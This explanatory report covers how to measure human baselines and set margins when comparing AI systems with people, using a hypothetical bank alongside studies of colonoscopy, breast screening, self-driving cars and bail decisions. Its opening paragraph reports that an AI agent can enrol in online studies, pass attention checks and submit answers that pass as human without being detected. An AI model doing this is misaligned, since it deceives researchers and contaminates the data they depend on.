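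Researchers sometimes don't know that AI took part. Fernandez and colleagues warn that an AI agent can sign up for an online study, pass its attention checks and submit answers that look human. Current detection methods don't catch this, so a baseline from anonymous online participants may already include AI answers. The risk is lower for the bank because it knows its analysts, but regardless of its policy, it should still check whether they paste customer files into a chatbot.

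### Checking someone else's baseline

The items on human baselines in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, apply to almost any task, so they can serve as a checklist. The minimum that a report must contain includes the time limit and the tools that people had. Full credit also requires details such as their motivation and the time they actually spent.

| What the standard asks for | What to ask if the report omits it |
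|---|---|
| How many people took part, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them | Do these people do this work for a living? Did the vendor choose them? |
| The average human score, with a measure of uncertainty | Could chance explain the gap? How far apart were the best and worst scores? |
| Any difference between the human test and the AI test | Did both get the same cases, instructions and answer format? |
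| The time allowed and the time a typical question took | Did people run out of time, or give up early? |
| The tools and resources people had | Could they use what they use at work? Could they use AI? |
| How the researchers motivated people, and any problems during the test | Did anyone gain by doing well? |
| If there is no human baseline, the reason and another comparison | Would a baseline have been too costly, or merely unflattering? |

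Weak answers to these questions can mislead in opposite directions. McCaslin and colleagues worry that a poor human sample will set the baseline too low and make a dangerous AI model look more dangerous than it is. For the bank, a low baseline makes the AI look safer to use than it is. A reader should therefore ask who benefits from a low human score.

Even careful reports can leave out human scores. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines the reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published with new models in spring 2025. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model with earlier Gemini models but gave no scores for human experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, the model was ahead on three of six tests and plausibly level on the other three. Without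 those scores, readers could see that the model had improved but not how it compared with experts.

Adding a human score from elsewhere can also mislead if the humans took a different version of the test. On a virology test, the experts had to pick every correct answer from a list, while Gemini had to pick only one. OpenAI's models o1 and o3 both scored 59% when they had to pick one answer, but 35% and 44% when they had to pick them all. The experts would probably also have scored higher on the easier version, so the comparison makes Gemini look better relative to them than it should.

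The standard allows a report to omit the human baseline if the comparison would be unlawful, too expensive, or uninformative because weaker models already beat experts by a wide margin. It then calls for another reference point, such as a threshold set by a panel of experts or the score of a stronger model. It also says that comparing models only with each other can hide how capable they have all become.

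For workplace decisions, the checklist should also cover how common real cases were in the human test, whether people knew which cases counted, who supplied the reference answers, and when the test took place relative to the arrival of AI.

### Measuring before the AI arrives

McCaslin and colleagues recommend human baselines partly because human performance is more stable than that of the latest AI models. Human performance may be less stable once people start to work with AI.

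Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI software to highlight possible growths on screen. Colonoscopists' skill is usually measured by the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. In examinations done without AI, that share fell from 28.4% of 795 in the three months before the software arrived to 22.4% of 648 in the three months after, a difference of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

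The study, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, was observational. Nobody randomly assigned doctors to use the software or go without it, so something else may have changed at the same time. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for everything. Venet Osmani, a researcher in clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, told the Science Media Centre that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Doctors may have been busier or more tired. But Omer Ahmad, a London gastroenterologist who wrote the journal's accompanying commentary, saw the result as early clinical evidence that using AI can erode skills.

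In the same study, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before it was introduced. Trials of such software have usually found that it raises detection, so the lower rate suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed, although a real loss of skill could have contributed. The study justifies concern about lost skills, but it doesn't show how large the loss is.

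Whatever the cause, the baseline depends on when it is measured. A hospital that measured its doctors before introducing the software would have a baseline of 28.4%, and its doctors using AI would fall short of it. If the hospital waited three months, the baseline would be 22.4%, and the same doctors using AI would pass. The invented bank needs to measure its analysts before it starts using AI. If it has already started, alerts from before that date are better evidence than a new test, as long as the bank still has the files the analysts saw.

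### Freezing the baseline or updating it

An organisation measures a frozen baseline before it introduces the AI, then keeps that measurement. This baseline records the human performance the organisation gave up, and it can't fall as people lose practice. But it goes out of date as criminals change their methods, rules change and the mix of customers shifts. A rolling baseline, which the organisation measures again at intervals, keeps up with these changes. However, the AI can then pass merely because people have become worse at the job.

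Suppose the bank's process missed 18% of suspicious alerts before the AI arrived, and the AI missed 15%. Three years later the AI misses 20%, and the analysts, who now rarely review an alert themselves, miss 24% when they do. The AI passes the rolling baseline of 24% by 4 points but fails the frozen baseline of 18% by 2. The rolling result shows what would happen if the bank switched the AI off tomorrow. The frozen result shows that customers and the police are getting a worse service than they had before the AI arrived.

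The bank should keep both and treat the frozen baseline as the minimum. If the AI falls below it, the bank should first find out whether the alerts have become harder. It could rerun the AI on a sealed set of alerts from the original measurement. If the AI does as well as it did the first time, the new alerts are probably harder and the frozen 18% is no longer a fair minimum. This check fails if the AI has since been trained on the sealed alerts, so the bank shouldn't share them with the vendor.

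A rolling baseline needs people who still do the work. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations keep a proportion of decisions for people, which maintains their skills and produces examples for training the AI. At 30 alerts a day each, the bank's 40 analysts handle about 144,000 alerts in six months. If the bank reserved 5% of these for analysts, it would have 7,200 alerts, about 144 of them suspicious, and each analyst would spend one day a month on them.

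The bank must choose the reserved alerts at random before the AI judges them. If it sends people the alerts that are difficult for the AI, the people's miss rate will look worse than it is. Analysts should decide without seeing the AI's answer. The AI can then judge the same alerts in the background, which lets the bank compare the two directly, and a specialist can review each disagreement before the bank acts. Without these checks, the reserved alerts would lead to about four extra missed cases every six months, if people still miss 18% and the AI misses 15%. The analysts may relax a little if they know the AI is checking them, and seeded cases would help to show whether they do.

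One day a month without AI may not be enough to keep analysts skilled. In the Polish centres, doctors did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI during the second period, and their detection rate without it still fell. If lost skill was the cause, reserving 5% of alerts will let the bank measure how good its analysts are now but won't keep them as good as they were. A small team that reviews alerts full time without AI might keep its skills better. The 5% share would occupy two analysts, though two people are too few to represent the other 38.

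In its baseline statement, the bank already promised to measure the process again if staffing, tools or rules change. It should also decide in advance on other triggers for measuring people before the next yearly check, such as:

- a rise of a fifth or more in the number of alerts each analyst handles
- a new type of laundering that the seeded cases don't cover
- a drop in the share of seeded cases that people catch

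The last trigger needs a numerical limit because the monthly count will vary by chance. If the bank sends 40 seeded suspicious cases a month through the human process, and that process misses 18% on average, the bank should expect about seven misses a month. Twelve or more would happen by chance in about 4% of months, so a limit of 12 would cause one false alarm roughly every two years. Reid and colleagues would also track how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they overrule the system. A reviewer who starts to spend half as long on each alert may be getting better or may have stopped reading, and the next batch of seeded cases would help show which.

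## Setting the margin and the size of the test

The bank now has reference answers and a measured human baseline, but it still needs a rule for deciding whether the AI did well enough. The existing process caught 164 of 200 suspicious alerts and the AI caught 170, but with so few suspicious alerts, a lead of six could be luck.

### Parity, non-inferiority and superiority

Drug regulators know this problem well, because researchers often have to compare a new drug with an existing one when a placebo would be unethical. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft for public comment, bases every verdict on the 95% confidence interval, the range of differences that are plausible given the data. For the bank, the difference would be the AI's catch rate minus the people's.

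- **Superiority** means that the whole interval lies above zero, so the AI is better.
- **Non-inferiority** means that the whole interval lies above −Δ, where Δ is the non-inferiority margin. The AI may be slightly worse, but not by more than Δ.
- **Parity** means that the two perform equally well. No test can prove that two rates are identical, so the version that researchers can test is what EMA calls equivalence, in which the whole interval lies between −Δ and +Δ.

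Superiority is the right test when better decisions are the reason for buying the AI, or when the existing process is too weak to be worth matching. Non-inferiority suits an AI that offers another benefit, such as speed or relief from a staff shortage. Equivalence suits cases where a difference in either direction causes trouble. For example, if the bank replaced one alert-reviewing system with another, many more flags would overwhelm its investigators and many fewer would suggest missed cases. The British draft standard for self-driving vehicles uses the word "equivalent" but calls this a minimum, so it is a non-inferiority standard with no stated margin.

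People often mistakenly claim parity when a test shows "no significant difference". Suppose people catch 40 of 50 suspicious alerts and the AI catches 35 of another 50. The difference is not statistically significant, but the test is too small to show much. Based on the 95% confidence interval, the AI could be anywhere from 27 points worse to 7 points better.

A badly run test also makes people and the AI look more alike, which helps the AI pass a non-inferiority test. Suppose people catch 80% of truly suspicious alerts and the AI catches 74%, but a fifth of the alerts labeled suspicious in the answer key are harmless, and both flag 5% of those. The measured rates are then 65% and 60.2%, so a true gap of 6 points shrinks to 4.8. Mistakes in the answer key can decide the result, as in Huyut's sanctions test, where AI models passed a 2-point margin only because of 21 faulty records.

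### Choosing the margin

Suppose the bank first considers a margin of 5 percentage points. It handles about 288,000 alerts a year, 5,760 of them suspicious, so this margin would allow up to 288 more missed cases a year. The existing process catches 82% of suspicious alerts and the average reviewer working alone catches 75%, so the extra checks add about 7 points. With a 5-point margin, the bank could lose most of that gain and still report that the AI was no worse than the process. A 3-point margin would keep more than half of the gain and allow up to about 173 more missed cases a year.

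Drug researchers use similar reasoning when they require a new drug to keep a set fraction of the old one's benefit. But the EMA warns that keeping a fraction doesn't by itself justify a margin, because losing even a small part of a large benefit may be unacceptable. It recommends asking experts and patient representatives what loss they would tolerate. The bank could ask its investigators, the police and perhaps groups that represent fraud victims.

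EMA also says that a company should not justify a wider margin by the new product's expected convenience or by the size of trial it can afford. A bank that can test only 200 suspicious alerts should therefore admit that it can't rule out a shortfall of 2 points, rather than widen the margin until the AI passes.

The bank should write the margin into its baseline statement before anyone sees the results. It can plan to test for non-inferiority and then for superiority. If a superiority test fails, switching to a non-inferiority test is rarely acceptable to the EMA, since the new margin may have been chosen to fit the data.

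### How many cases the test needs

If separate sets of cases go to people and to the AI, the number of suspicious cases needed on each side is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p_H(1 − p_H) + p_A(1 − p_A)] / (Δ + p_A − p_H)²

Here p_H and p_A are the true catch rates of people and the AI. The value z₁ is 1.96 if the bank accepts a 2.5% chance of passing an AI whose shortfall equals the margin. The value z₂ is 0.842 if the bank wants an 80% chance of passing an AI that is as good as it expects, a chance that statisticians call the test's power. If both sides catch 80% and the margin is 5 points, then

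n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.16 + 0.16) / 0.05² ≈ 1,005.

Only 2% of alerts are suspicious, so the bank would need about 50,000 randomly chosen alerts on each side. Changing the assumptions can multiply that figure, as these approximate results show.

| Margin | True catch rates (people, AI) | Suspicious cases per side | Random alerts per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 80%, 80% | 1,005 | 50,000 |
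| 3 points | 80%, 80% | 2,790 | 140,000 |
| 5 points | 80%, 78% | 2,890 | 145,000 |
| 5 points | 80%, 82% | 490 | 25,000 |

An AI that is truly 2 points worse than people is within the 5-point margin, but showing this takes almost three times as many cases as it would for an AI that performs as well as people. The number of cases needed therefore depends as much on the AI's true performance as on the margin.

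The bank could collect 100,000 alerts in about four months, but judging them would take the panel of three specialists roughly 60 person-years. Most tests therefore use enriched samples, to which researchers add suspicious cases, either seeded or taken from past records.

As earlier examples showed, enriching the test with suspicious cases makes reviewers more likely to flag cases and inflates precision. Suspicious alerts taken from past reports to the authorities also bring back the problem of selective labels, because they include only cases the existing process caught. Seeded cases avoid this problem but are often variations of one another. Suppose 1,005 seeded cases are based on 40 schemes, about 25 cases each, and results within a scheme have a correlation of 0.1. These cases provide about as much information as 300 independent cases (1,005 / [1 + 24 × 0.1]).

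The bank can correct some of this by recording each alert's chance of selection and weighting the results to match the real mix of alerts. But weighting can't account for kinds of laundering that are missing from the sample.

### Why judging the same cases needs fewer of them

The bank can save more work by having people and the AI judge the same alerts. Some alerts are hard for everyone, and when the two sides see different sets, one side may get more of the hard ones by chance. With a shared set, only the alerts on which they disagree affect the comparison. If their true catch rates are equal, the test needs

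n = (z₁ + z₂)² × s / Δ²

suspicious cases, where s is the share of suspicious cases that one side catches and the other misses. In the bank's original 200, the AI caught 20 that the process missed, and the process caught 14 that the AI missed, so s is 17%. With a 5-point margin, the test needs about 534 suspicious cases, compared with 2,010 for two separate sets.

In the bank's existing results, the AI leads by 3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 8.7. The bank can conclude that the AI is non-inferior with a margin of 5 points, or barely with 3, but not with 2, and it can't conclude that the AI is superior. If the same catch rates had come from two separate sets of 200, the interval would run from −4.3 to 10.3, and the AI would fail the non-inferiority test with a 3-point margin.

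For example, in ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish breast screening study, one radiologist with AI and two radiologists without it judged the same mammograms from 58,344 women. According to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, the radiologist with AI found 261 cancers and the two radiologists found 250, a ratio of 1.04 (interval 1.00 to 1.09). The Swedish MASAI trial put different women in each group. Its interim analysis, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, covered 80,033 women and a similar number of cancers, about 244 with AI and 204 without. The ratio was 1.2, but the interval ran from 1.0 to 1.5, more than five times as wide as in ScreenTrustCAD.

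When people and the AI judge the same cases, the people must decide without seeing the AI's answer, which makes this design awkward for testing a tool that changes how they work. In cancer screening, each woman also receives only one course of care, so researchers have to split the women into groups to compare how many cancers surface later under each method.

### A full-scale example: MASAI

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports MASAI's main result. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to a process that used AI to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and to help them spot cancers.

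The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening doesn't detect and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of a woman's last screening. The margin was 20%, so the AI process could pass only if the data ruled out a rate more than 20% higher than the rate without AI. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88. The confidence interval for the ratio was 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI process passed because the upper end was below 1.20.

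The trial passed narrowly. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group. A rough calculation from those counts suggests that two more in the AI group would have pushed the upper limit just past 1.20. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. A 12% reduction is the best single estimate, but the data also fit an 18% increase, so the trial didn't show a reduction.

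The other results favour AI. The AI process caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for double reading, and both cleared 98.5% of healthy women. AI also cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. That saving is a good reason to accept non-inferiority as the test. The higher catch rate is weaker evidence of benefit than a drop in interval cancers, because it also rises when screening finds cancers that would never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a paper by an expert panel, says finding the extra cancers is probably a real benefit, since most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

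MASAI's margin is relative, so it becomes stricter as the existing process improves. With the bank's miss rate of 18%, a 20% margin would allow a rate of up to 21.6%, a shortfall of 3.6 points. If better staff brought the rate down to 10%, the same rule would allow a shortfall of only 2 points.

### How many false alarms a missed case is worth

A margin on misses alone can't settle the bank's choice, because the AI had 6 fewer misses than the existing process but 98 more false alarms. If R is the number of false alarms that do as much harm as one miss, the total harm in units of one false alarm is

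harm = R × misses + false alarms.

At R = 10, the existing process has the better (lower) score, 752 against the AI's 790, so the bank should keep it. At R = 30, the AI has the better score, 1,390 against 1,472. The scores are equal at an R of about 16, because the AI raises about 16 extra false alarms for each extra case it catches. Using a single ratio counts every miss as equally bad, though some do far more harm.

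Few managers can say offhand whether a missed case is as bad as 16 false alarms, but the bank can ask them an easier question. If a missed case is as bad as R false alarms, an alert is worth investigating when its chance of being suspicious is above 1 / (R + 1), which is about 6% when R is 16. The bank can show its managers some alerts of which about one in 17 proved suspicious and ask whether they would want all of them investigated. If they would, R is at least 16.

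The tie point depends on prevalence. If only 1% of alerts were suspicious, the AI would catch 3 more per 10,000 alerts and raise 99 more false alarms, so it would be the better choice only if a catch were worth more than 33 false alarms. The tie point is also uncertain, because the interval for the AI's extra catches runs from about 5 fewer to 17 more, while its extra false alarms number at least 40 or so. The bank can therefore be confident that the AI would create more work, but not that it would catch more criminals. If the true gain were only 2 catches, each would come with 49 extra false alarms.

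The bank's board, or its risk committee, should set R before the test, on a proposal from the executive responsible for financial crime. The vendor shouldn't set it, because it can choose a ratio at which its product wins. The data scientists who tune the system shouldn't set it by accident either, by picking a threshold without asking anyone. The bank pays for most of the wasted investigations, but crime victims bear much of the harm from misses, so a bank left to itself will tend to set R too low. The regulator should be able to see the figure and the reasons for it.

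### When the failure is too rare to count

Some failures are so rare and serious that the bank hopes to see none during the test. If it sees none in n independent cases, it can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3 / n. This is called the rule of three. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3 / n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

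If the AI catches all of 100 seeded terrorist-financing cases, its miss rate could still be as high as 3%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 300 cases without a miss. If one alert in 10,000 concerns terrorist financing, the bank would have to review about 3 million alerts to see 300 real cases, which would take more than ten years. The bank therefore has to use seeded cases, and it should make them as different from one another as possible, because 300 versions of one scheme test the AI on little more than one scheme.

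In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this calculation to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person died, the company would need about 435 million miles. Waymo's 56.7 million driverless miles, even with no deaths, would rule out only death rates about five times the human rate or higher.

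Proving that the cars are better than people takes far more driving. It would take about 11 billion miles if the cars had 20% fewer deaths, and 215 billion if they had 5% fewer. Kalra and Paddock note that a non-inferiority test could need fewer miles. By their formula, if society accepted cars with up to 20% more deaths and the cars in fact had 20% fewer, the test would take about 2.8 billion miles, which is still impractical before launch.

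Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same method needs only 3.9 million injury-free miles. Companies can therefore measure injuries and infer that deaths will fall too, but the inference could be wrong, since a car could avoid most minor collisions and still fail to avoid the rare ones that kill. Kalra and Paddock also treat the human rate as known and fixed. But people don't report every injury, and the death rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 between 1994 and 2013, so a real comparison would need even more miles.

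### How much better than people must AI be?

Nobody can prove that a car is safer before it carries passengers, so somebody has to decide how good is good enough to start. In RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and David Groves compared releasing cars that are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are nearly perfect, and argued for starting early. An early start saved more lives over the long term in all 500 scenarios they examined, and in most it did so in the near term too. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes one of these comparisons. If cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020 and become about 90% safer by 2035, they save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. If regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, the cars save 580,000.

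Little of that gain comes from the first 10% improvement in safety. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. By a rough calculation, cars that are 10% safer and cover 5% of miles would save about 185 lives a year, while cars that are 90% safer and cover 80% of miles would save about 26,600. The argument therefore depends on early sales making the cars improve and spread sooner. RAND says they would, because the software learns mainly from experience on the road. If it could learn almost as quickly from test fleets and simulation, a few years' delay would cause far fewer deaths.

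The effect on deaths also depends on who switches. If careful drivers crash half as often as the average driver, a car that is only 10% better than average is 80% more dangerous than they are. If they were the first 5% to switch, deaths would rise by about 740 a year. If drunk and exhausted drivers switched first, the car would save far more than 185 lives a year. Regulators could influence who switches first by, for example, starting with late-night taxis.

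Kalra herself thought that the right answer lay between "just better than average" and nearly perfect, because a public backlash against a crash could halt the whole industry. (Her husband was co-founder of a self-driving vehicle company, which RAND disclosed and said had no influence on the work.)

Surveys suggest that the public would want much more than 10%. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) surveyed 499 people, who lived in Tianjin, China, according to Tech Wire Asia's *How safe is 'safe enough' for self-driving cars?*. Half judged traffic risks from human-driven cars and half judged risks from self-driving ones. According to Insurance Journal (2018), the researchers concluded that self-driving cars would be tolerable if they were four to five times as safe as human drivers, or 75–80% fewer deaths. To be broadly acceptable, the cars would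 have to be a hundred times as safe as today's traffic, about as safe as trains and airliners. Liu warned in an interview, *Self-Driving Cars Can't Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, that a single survey was not conclusive.

In *How safe is safe enough?* (2021), Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan asked a representative sample of Americans how safe a self-driving taxi would have to be before they would ride in it. Only 11% would accept one that was 10% safer than the average driver. The answers depended strongly on how people rated their own driving, with those who thought themselves safer demanding safer cars. The median respondent believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. An experiment to correct these inflated views had little success.

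These answers are poor evidence of what the standard should be. Most people can't be much safer than average, so part of the demand rests on a mistake. Shariff and colleagues also asked half of the sample the same question about a human taxi driver, and those respondents set high thresholds too. The self-driving car clearly fared worse only at the 75% and 90% levels. People regularly take taxis without knowing anything about the driver's record, which suggests that they ask for more in a survey than they insist on in practice.

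The surveys are better evidence of what might happen after an early launch. Cars that few people will ride in save few lives and drive few miles, so low demand would weaken the mechanism Kalra and Groves rely on. Waymo's reported 85% reduction in serious-injury crashes already exceeds the four-to-five-times level for that kind of harm, at least compared with average drivers. Waymo achieved this by running its own taxis rather than selling cars to the public, so a limited service can be a workable middle course.

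The case for starting early is weaker for the bank. Its AI would learn little from use, because nobody finds out what happened in most of the alerts it closes. Unlike taxi passengers, customers and crime victims also can't opt out. The bank could still limit the risk by giving the AI a random tenth of the alerts while people decide the rest. If the AI were 5 points worse than the existing process, the bank would miss about 29 more cases a year, compared with 288 if it had switched completely.

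## Comparing people alone, AI alone and people using AI

The bank has so far compared its analysts with an AI system that decides by itself. Many organisations instead plan to have the AI recommend a decision and a person accept or reject it. The error rate of this arrangement depends on which recommendations people accept, so the bank can't work it out from the separate error rates of the analysts and the AI. It has to test people alone, AI alone and people using AI.

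Suppose the bank tries all three on its original 10,000 alerts and considers one missed case as bad as 30 false alarms.

| Arrangement | Suspicious alerts caught (of 200) | False alarms (of 9,800) | Total harm, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing process | 164 | 392 | 1,472 |
| AI alone | 170 | 490 | 1,390 |
| Analysts using AI | 167 | 450 | 1,440 |

The vendor can truthfully say that its tool improves the analysts' decisions, but the bank would do less harm by letting the AI decide alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, use "human augmentation" for a combination that beats people alone and "human-AI synergy" for one that beats both people alone and AI alone.

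Augmentation is the right test where the law or safety concerns rule out full automation. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) points out that in other settings most people expect synergy, since otherwise they would use the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. A bank that must involve a person should still measure the AI alone, because the result shows how much the requirement lowers or raises accuracy.

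### What hundreds of experiments found

*AutoAnalysis* is a meta-analysis that updates itself as researchers publish new studies. The October 2026 version combines 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People using AI did better than people alone, with an average effect of g = 0.53 (confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, 0.53 means the average person using AI scores higher than about 70% of people without it.

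Only 171 of the results, from 54 experiments, came with a test of the AI alone. In those, people using AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, with g = −0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18). Part of this shortfall may come from the method. If people and AI are equally good but happen to score 78% and 82% in a small experiment, the comparison uses 82%, which is too high. Removing eight outlying experiments also shrinks the effect to −0.20. The shortfall is probably real, but it may well be smaller than −0.35.

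More than 90% of the variation between results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, so the bank can't use the averages to predict how its own analysts will perform. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by a wide margin when the AI was the stronger of the two, but not when people were stronger. Combinations did better on both tests when people and AI handled different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as ideas for future experiments, because they compared many features without correcting for the number of comparisons and the features often occur together.

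The researchers also warn that small experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which may mean that weaker results went unpublished. The analysis excludes preprints and papers in other languages, and it mixes measures of speed, accuracy and creativity. AI agents chose the papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and an AI model from another developer checked a further 30. That model agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. These checks are reassuring but small, and none were independent of the project.

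The 2024 meta-analysis, done by hand, had reached a similar result. It covered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people using AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of people alone or AI alone did better (g = −0.23). In one of the experiments, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people using the AI 69%. When the same researchers ran the experiment with pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people using the AI 90%.

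A person who sees the AI's answer changes the score only by overriding it. The combined accuracy is the AI's accuracy, plus the share of cases in which an override corrects a mistake, minus the share in which an override replaces a right answer with a wrong one. People spoiled 4 more answers in every 100 than they corrected with the hotel reviews, but corrected 17 more than they spoiled with the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to trust it. That would be a problem for the bank, because its AI is better than its average reviewer.

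Training might improve people's sense of when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 papers behind the 2024 result and finds that most of the experiments did little to help people learn how reliable the AI was. Studies that gave people both the AI's explanations and feedback on outcomes tended to show synergy, while those that gave explanations without feedback tended to show losses. Other differences between the studies might explain this pattern, but it suggests that an analyst who never learns whether a closed alert was harmless will struggle to judge the AI's advice.

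### When the AI is much better than the person using it

Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, ran a randomised trial at Yale with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Each did a professional task, such as revising a financial report or evaluating a contract, either without AI or with one of 13 language models. Experienced professionals graded the work from 0 to 7.

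On analysis and writing tasks, people without AI averaged 3.52 and people with it averaged 4.34. Models working alone scored steadily higher the more computing power was used to train them, and the best averaged above 6. But people using AI scored about 4.35 whichever model they had, which was better than the weakest models alone (3.3–3.7) and worse than the strongest.

The trial has become known as evidence about human review. The blog post *Human Review as the AI Bottleneck* (Fuqua, 2026) describes reviewers who edit strong work back towards the average. However, the trial's participants did the task themselves with a chatbot rather than reviewing finished work, and they may never have given it the full instructions that produced the best answers. A grade of 5 or more doubled their pay, and an excellent answer from the strongest models would often have earned this bonus, so many participants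 either never obtained such an answer or didn't recognise it. The trial can't show which happened, and the two problems need different remedies.

People using AI also finished sooner, a benefit that grades don't measure. As a result, they earned 81% more per minute before bonuses across all tasks. A company that can't let the AI work alone might find this reason enough to have people use it.

### A trial in a Wisconsin court

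Experiments like these use tasks with known answers, but *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) tested the three arrangements on real decisions with selective labels. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to require cash bail or release the person on a signed promise. An algorithm called the Public Safety Assessment scores the person's risk from age and nine facts about criminal history, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the recommendation. Their interim data cover 1,891 cases.

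Random assignment solves part of the selective-labels problem. If a judge decides 1,000 randomly chosen cases with the recommendation and 1,000 without it, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released on a promise, even though nobody knows that number. If the judge releases 620 such people on a promise with the recommendation and 600 without it, unnecessary bail has fallen by about 20 cases. The researchers can therefore estimate the change in false alarms without identifying any individual false alarm.

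The algorithm made a recommendation in every case, including those in which the judge never saw it, so the researchers could also evaluate the algorithm alone. According to the study's preprint, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), the judge and the algorithm disagreed on 284 of the 943 cases without advice. In 195 of these, the algorithm was harsher and the judge released the person, so the records show what happened. The outcome is unknown only in the other 89, in which the algorithm would have released the person but the judge required bail. The researchers calculated the best and worst possible results for those cases, which gave a range narrow enough to be useful.

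The algorithm's advice did not clearly improve the judge's decisions. It raised the judge's agreement with the algorithm by only about 6 percentage points, and the judge required cash bail in about 25% of cases with or without the advice. The algorithm alone would have required cash bail in about 36% of cases, imposing substantially more unnecessary bail without clearly reducing the number of people released and then rearrested.

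As with the bank's choice, the result depends on how bad one error is compared with the other. The judge was clearly better than the algorithm if unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that ends in a new arrest. Below that ratio the result was unclear, and the algorithm was not clearly better at any ratio the researchers tried. In the preprint's analysis of new violent crime alone, the judge was clearly better at ratios of 0.35 and above.

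This seems to conflict with the New York study, in which Kleinberg and colleagues' algorithm ranked defendants better than judges did. But the Wisconsin algorithm is a simple points system, and its recommendation includes a policy about how much risk to accept, so a more lenient formula might have done better. The researchers also tried Llama 3, a now-old language model, and it too was less accurate than the judge. The trial covers one county, and the researchers call their analysis of the interim data an illustration of the method. Still, the result fits Dyevre's (2026) review of research on AI in courts, in *Man and Machine*, which concludes that such aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

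### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

People can misuse advice by accepting wrong recommendations (automation bias) or rejecting right ones (unwarranted overriding). The breast-screening arbitrators who overruled the AI on 93 cancers made the second mistake, though they had some reason to distrust it.

In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues studied people who knew that a language model was right most of the time but not always. In one experiment, 192 online participants answered hard questions outside their expertise with the help of a model that was right 75% of the time. Some read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it, which improved their accuracy when the model was wrong, but not overall. In another experiment, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.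 An analyst who can search the web may therefore still miss the AI's mistakes.

The bank can measure both errors by splitting its results according to whether the AI was right. In the table of three arrangements, the AI was wrong on 520 alerts, with 30 misses and 490 false alarms. Suppose the analysts corrected 6 of the misses and 120 of the false alarms. They accepted the other 394 wrong recommendations, or 76%. They overrode 89 of the 9,480 correct ones, clearing 9 suspicious alerts that the AI had caught and flagging 80 harmless ones that it had cleared.

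The analysts corrected 126 of the AI's wrong decisions and changed 89 correct ones to wrong ones, so accuracy rose. However, they caught 3 fewer suspicious alerts than the AI alone. With one miss weighted as equal to 30 false alarms, the 3 extra misses outweigh the 40 false alarms the analysts avoided. Reporting only the overall override rate of about 2% would hide these effects.

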